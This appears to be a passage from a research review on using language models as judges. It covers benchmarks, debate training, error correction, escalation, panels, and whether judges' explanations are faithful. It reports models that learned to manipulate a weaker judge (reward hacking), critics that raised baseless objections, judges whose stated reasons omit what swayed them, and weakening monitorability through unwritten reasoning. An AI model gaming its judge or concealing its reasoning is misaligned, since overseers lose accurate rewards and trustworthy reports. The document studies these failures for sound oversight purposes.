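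*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of newer judges. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document and planted one flaw in one turn of the worse conversation. To get credit, a judge had to name the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The researchers kept 652 of 1,200 pairs. They rated 21 judges with the Bradley-Terry model, treating each pair as an opponent that the judge beats or loses to.

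Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 1,959 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867, and gpt-oss-20b scored lowest, with 762. On this scale, a 92-point lead multiplies the odds of a fully correct verdict by about 1.7, and the gap between first and last multiplies them by almost 1,000. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1,510, and none of four rewritten prompts raised it to the level of the older Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute this to Opus 4.7 choosing to reason too little before answering.

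The ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. When Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed. This looks like the self-preference described earlier.

In *RankJudge*, a manual check of 120 pairs found 17 with ambiguous or faulty labels, mostly among the hardest pairs. The test also doesn't measure how well these judges handle pushback, because none of the seven planted flaws is giving in to a mistaken user. The closest is self-contradiction, in which the assistant goes back on an earlier correct claim.

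### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains for a long time on a weaker judge's verdicts, and whether a critic helps. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged solutions that a stronger model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote for competition-style maths problems. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Repeated voting averages out random errors, but if a bad argument misleads the judge every time, all eight votes are wrong. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

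With ordinary AI feedback, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to influence the judge instead of solving more problems. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The judge's reasoning also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Tricks for persuading the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, presumably because one trick can work on many problems.

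In the debate version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted. The same model played solver and critic, and the critic received whatever share of the votes the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, about two points higher than without debate. This closed about 45% of the gap to a model trained directly on the answer key, which reached 77.3%. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. This stability matters more than the two-point gain because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

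The critic may not be the only reason reward hacking was delayed. To keep debate training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. Slower training might itself have caused the delay. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't rule this out.

The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Telling it to be honest made no difference in the end. The critic was rewarded for rejections, so it learned to quibble with correct solutions just as a critic told to attack did. Turning off the judge's reasoning made it easier to exploit, but letting the solver answer the critic made up for much of the loss. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training than they did for the single verdicts that Elasky and colleagues studied.

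In another experiment, the judge compared two solutions and the winner got the reward, as in the kettle example. The model learned to exploit this judge faster than a judge that assessed a single solution, because the comparing judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. This was a preliminary test on maths, but it suggests that side-by-side comparison does not necessarily make a judge safe to train on.

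Wells and colleagues (2026) got a more mixed result in a similar experiment. According to Carro and colleagues, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The critic raised harsh, baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Accuracy could still rise because better solutions were presumably still more likely to be approved than worse ones, even by an overly strict judge. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, by contrast, the judge approved wrong solutions, and accuracy fell.

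The two experiments are hard to compare directly. Kenton and colleagues note that the model used by Wells and colleagues had already mastered most of its easier dataset, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning. Both experiments used maths problems with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic arguments when a question has no checkable answer.

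## When oversight can rely on a model's verdict

A model judge could do other jobs besides training a chatbot. Suppose a judge flags 12% of the posts that users report to a platform. The platform could use the flags to choose which posts its moderators read first, to estimate how many reported posts break a rule, or to suspend accounts without human review. The judge makes the same mistakes in each job, but a wrong flag takes up a minute of a moderator's time when it sets the reading order, whereas an innocent user may lose their account when suspension is automatic.

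### The argument for reliance

Relying on a verdict means acting on it without working out the answer some other way. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The judge is accurate on this class of dispute.
2. Changes that shouldn't matter don't change its verdicts.
3. It stays accurate when the parties adapt to it.
4. The overseer knows its error rate from a fresh sample of cases that people have checked.
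5. It passes doubtful cases to a person or a stronger process.
6. Therefore, the overseer can act on the remaining verdicts.

Even if all five premises are true, some verdicts will be wrong. The premises only give the overseer a good idea of how many, and some reason to think that the errors don't all hurt the same party. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

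### Accuracy on one class of dispute

A high test score can come from a mix of cases that differs from the overseer's own. A score from one try per question also doesn't show how often the judge would fail on a slightly different version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group.

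Independent errors would explain most of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors that fall independently, gets four answers in a row right $0.97^4$, or about 89%, of the time. The result is therefore consistent with 97% accuracy, and it means that the errors are spread over many questions instead of concentrated in a few. If a customer makes four claims, a judge with 97% accuracy has about an 11% chance of getting at least one wrong.

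The kind of question mattered more. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. So a shop whose judge does well on written complaints still knows little about how the judge handles blurry photographs of doorsteps.

The shop can measure the judge's accuracy separately for each class of claim and rely on the judge only where it does well. But the estimate is imprecise for a class with few cases. If the judge is right on 47 of 50 photograph cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 84%.

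### Changes that shouldn't matter

Current judges are much less sensitive to order than older ones, but order is only one of the irrelevant features that can change a verdict. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how often twelve such features changed a judge's verdict. The overall rate was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.3% for o4-mini, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge with a low overall rate can still have a serious weakness. For o4-mini, the rates for individual features ranged from 5.6% to 30.5%, with length the highest and race next at 25.5%.

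No list of features is complete, and the overseer may introduce one without noticing. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt but kept the answers it judged the same. When most of the examples ended in "yes", the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another. An equally large majority of "no" examples had no comparable effect. A shop could make this mistake by showing its model five sample refunds and one refusal, and swapping the parties would not reveal it.

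The overseer doesn't have to think of every feature in advance, though. It can remove many of them by using neutral labels and a balanced set of examples. A bias nobody thought of will still produce wrong verdicts, which will turn up when people check a random sample of cases. To see who the errors hurt, the checkers need to count them separately for each kind of party.

### Parties who adapt

If dishonest customers notice which claims succeed, they will make more claims of that kind, and the judge's accuracy will fall even though the judge hasn't changed. Reward hacking during training is the extreme version of this, and Carro and colleagues call preventing it an open challenge.

 

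Some language models can be trusted as judges outside the laboratory. Manipulation is a concern only when somebody gains from the verdict and can learn how the judge responds. This is not a concern for a model that sorts ten-year-old complaints for a historian, for example. Where parties can adapt, the overseer has to keep measuring the judge's error rate, because last year's figure may no longer apply.

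### Correcting for known errors

An overseer that knows how often a judge errs can work out how common a problem really is. Let $\theta$ be the true share of violations, $q_1$ the share of violations that the judge catches and $q_0$ the share of innocent cases that it clears. The judge flags the violations it catches plus the innocent cases it fails to clear, so the share it flags is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

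Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. Suppose the platform's judge flags 12% of reported posts, catches 80% of true violations and clears 95% of innocent posts. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.12 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.07}{0.75} \approx 9.3\%$$

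For 7,500 reported posts, the numbers are:

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 340 | 900 |
| Cleared | 140 | 6,460 | 6,600 |
| Total | 700 | 6,800 | 7,500 |

About 38% of the flags are wrong (340 of 900). The correction gives the platform a good estimate of how many reported posts break a rule, but it doesn't show which 340 flags are mistakes. If the platform suspended every flagged author, it would punish 340 innocent users and miss 140 guilty ones. The platform can therefore rely on this judge to estimate how many posts break a rule, but not to decide whom to punish.

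The correction works less well with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For the judge in the example, the denominator is 0.75, so a one-point error in the flag rate shifts the estimate by 1.3 points. For a judge that catches 55% of violations and clears 60% of innocent posts, the denominator is 0.15, and the same error shifts the estimate by 6.7 points.

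It also fails if the error rates are out of date. Suppose rule-breakers adapt until the judge catches only half of violations, while the true rate stays at 9.3%. The judge now flags 9.2% of posts, and correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 5.6%. The platform would report a 40% fall in violations that had not happened.

### How many human checks a judge can save

The error rates have to come from cases that people have checked, including cases the judge cleared, since all of its misses are among those. The sample also has to be large. A random sample of 500 posts would contain only about 47 violations, so if the measured catch rate were 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%.

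Another method starts from the human checks and uses the judge to refine them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives the formula, which is called PPI++:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the share of violations that people found in the sample, $p_{\text{sample}}$ and $p_{\text{all}}$ are the shares that the judge flagged in the sample and in the other cases, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Suppose people find violations in 9% of the 500 sampled posts, and the judge flags 11% of those posts but 12% of the rest. The sample probably contained a slightly lower share of violations than the rest, so the estimate should go up. For this judge the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 9.6%.

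If the judge's verdicts cost almost nothing, this method saves a fraction $r^2$ of the human checks, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. For the judge in the example, $r^2$ is about 0.45, so 500 human checks with this method are as useful as about 910 without it. A judge that caught 95% of violations and cleared 99% of innocent posts would save about 85% of the checks.

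*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limits how much a judge can help oversee systems more capable than itself, for which human labels are hardest to get.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels are needed for a given precision. It accepts replacing people with models where the question is well defined and errors have minor consequences, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for questions that involve values, such as safety assessments.

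The people who check the sample also make mistakes. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews research on human graders, including a British medical exam in which examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. Errors of that size matter a lot when violations are rare. If reviewers misjudged one post in 25 at random, a true violation rate of 9.3% would look like 12.6%, because there are far more posts without violations to misjudge.

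The platform can reduce this problem by having two people check each sampled post without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's, and by mixing in posts with a known answer. It could then correct the reviewers' figures with the same formula. These steps don't help when nobody can check the cases, as with work beyond any human expert. An overseer can then test the judge only on problems with known answers, and has to hope that its error rate carries over to the cases nobody can check.

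### Escalating doubtful cases

A judge that is right 85% of the time may be right 95% of the time on the cases where it is confident. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses this idea to guarantee a level of agreement with people that the overseer chooses, such as 80%. The method finds how confident the judge must be to reach that level. It measures confidence by having the model imitate several annotators and checking how far they agree. A cheaper model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first isn't confident enough. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict and could go to a person.

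The promise is based on a set of human-labelled cases. Suppose a shop has 500 of them, and its judge is at least 90% confident on 400. The judge disagrees with the human labels on 48 of those 400, or 12%. Allowing for chance, the shop can be 95% sure that the true disagreement rate at 90% confidence or higher is no more than about 15%. It can then promise 85% agreement on the claims that the judge decides, and send the remaining fifth or so to its staff.

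On part of Chatbot Arena, where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the cases. That is a good result for comparing chatbot answers, but an error rate of nearly one in five would be too high for a shop deciding claims.

The guarantee also has assumptions that disputes can easily break. New cases must resemble the labelled ones, which they won't if the parties adapt. Agreement with people is evidence of accuracy only if those people judge well. And the guarantee covers the average across all cases, so the judge can do much worse on some kinds of case. If a judge has a 3% error rate on 900 ordinary claims and a 50% error rate, no better than a coin toss, on 100 claims with doctored photographs, its overall error rate is 7.7%, which still meets a guarantee of 90% agreement.

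The most serious problem is a confident but wrong verdict, because nothing triggers an escalation. In a small exploratory comparison on graduate-level science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. All four models tested got six of the 46 questions wrong. A calibrated threshold limits how often confident errors occur on average, but only a random check of confident verdicts will show where they occur. The shop should therefore send its staff a few of the easy-looking claims along with the doubtful ones.

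### Panels and shared errors

An overseer could ask more models instead of asking a person. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the second and third judges add cost but no accuracy. Real panels fall in between, and in recent measurements they are close to the second case.

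Kohli tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on language questions, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar comparison of 15 models on legal questions. The table compares the majority vote with the best single model.

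| Material | Models | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) | Predicted for independent errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| The same task, other sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Which explanation fits better? (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
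| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 | – |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the panels, because an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best. But the panels do far worse than they would if the models' errors were independent. In the legal test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

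Choosing judges from different developers helped only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 for judges from different developers and about 0.44 for judges from the same one, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different developers. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors slightly more alike. Using more accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models shared more of their errors.

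Some of this overlap may come from the choice of questions. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed, and counted the majority answer as right. On the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to 2.7 independent judges, which is better but still far fewer than nine. People share errors too, though ten people were equivalent to four to six independent ones.

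Choosing a panel's members more carefully brings a small gain in accuracy. Li and colleagues replaced up to two of the strongest models in panels of five or seven with weaker models that made different mistakes, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Carro and colleagues found no panel format that significantly improved how well models judged debates.

Panels are more useful for finding doubtful cases. On the first task in the table, Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous and 63.1% when they weren't. An overseer could send the split cases to people, but the judges split on 68% of these questions. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong about one time in eleven, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had erred independently.

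### What written reasons can show

An overseer might hope to catch bad verdicts by reading the judge's explanation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations mention what influenced the verdict. Six models compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of fiction texts, and gave a short reason for each choice. Labels dated one text in each pair to 1950 and the other to 2025, and the researchers then swapped the labels. The table shows, for five of the models, how far the swap shifted choices towards the text labelled as newer and how often the reasons mentioned the date.

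| Judge | Shift, factual (%) | Date mentioned, factual (%) | Shift, fiction (%) | Date mentioned, fiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71% on fiction and never mentioned the date. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had earlier reported that models also failed to mention dates or labels identifying the writer as a person or an AI.

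Preferring the newer of two factual answers isn't always a bias, since scientific knowledge changes, but that makes it more surprising that recency never appeared in most models' stated reasons. The output format may partly explain this, because it required the choice before the reason and called for only a concise reason. All six models are also old by now.

Newer models reason at length before they answer, but this may not solve the problem. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let overseers follow what a model is doing are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

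One of these properties is the need to write hard reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. Deciding a refund claim takes much less thought, so a current model could settle the case before writing any explanation. The institute tested problem-solving rather than judging, and the result shows only that a model could decide a case this way, not that it usually does.

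Written reasons are still useful because a reason can justify a verdict without having caused it. If the judge writes that the photograph shows number 16 and the customer lives at number 14, a person can check the photograph. If the reason is correct, the refund is too, however the model arrived at it. But this tells the overseer little about the next claim, where the hidden cause may produce a wrong verdict. To learn about causes, the overseer needs an invariance test, which *Faithful or Fabricated?* recommends as a practical substitute for checking whether explanations are faithful. The judge must keep both its verdict and its explanation the same to pass.

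### Matching uses to premises

Few uses need all five premises. The table shows what each one requires.

| Use | Accurate | Unmoved by irrelevant changes | Stable when parties adapt | Known error rate | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases for people to read | Better than chance | Desirable | Desirable | No | No |
| Estimating how common a problem is | Better than chance | Only for comparing groups | Only if error rates are old | Essential | No |
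| Deciding reversible cases | Yes | Yes | If parties return | Yes | Good appeals can partly replace it |
| Supplying rewards | Right more often than wrong on every kind of choice | Yes | Essential | Yes, throughout training | No, since doubtful cases can be dropped |
| Blocking or allowing a high-stakes action | Very | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sorting is the least demanding use of a judge. In the example of the 7,500 reported posts, moderators who start with the 900 flagged ones will find 560 violations, whereas 900 posts picked at random would contain about 84. The 340 wrong flags do little harm because a person reads each post before acting on it. But if the moderators never get to the other 6,600 posts, the judge has decided those cases, and the 140 people who reported real violations among them have lost.

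Reversible decisions need more accuracy, but a good appeals process can catch some of the errors. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their own programs in 546 sittings. The examiner recorded grades without human review, and students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Students filed 23 appeals over 461 graded results. Thirteen came from one recurring error, which the staff corrected for every affected student. A human examiner would have needed about 146 hours for the sittings alone, while running the system took about 40 hours of a teaching assistant's time.

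This encouraging example shows how appeals can expose an error that a model makes repeatedly. But students rarely appeal a grade that is too high, so the low number of appeals is weak evidence of accuracy, as it is in content moderation.

Using a judge's verdicts as training rewards is unusual because training can tolerate a lot of random error but very little error in one direction, and because training is designed to make the model adapt to the judge. If the process includes a critic, the audit that Elasky and colleagues propose takes little effort to run beforehand. It tests whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

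High-stakes actions are different because serious harm is usually rare. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, one of which would do serious damage, and a judge with the same error rates as before reviews them all. It will block about 500 harmless actions and has a one-in-five chance of letting the harmful one through. The judge may be useful for flagging actions for human review, since a person can release a blocked action a few minutes later. Relying on it to allow actions is riskier, because nobody reviews the actions it clears.

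Showing that a judge is good enough to allow such actions by itself takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than one harmful action in 1,000, an overseer would need to test it on about 3,000 harmful cases and see it catch every one. Very few organisations have records of 3,000 real cases, so the rest would have to write most of theirs, and a judge may spot invented harm more easily than real harm.
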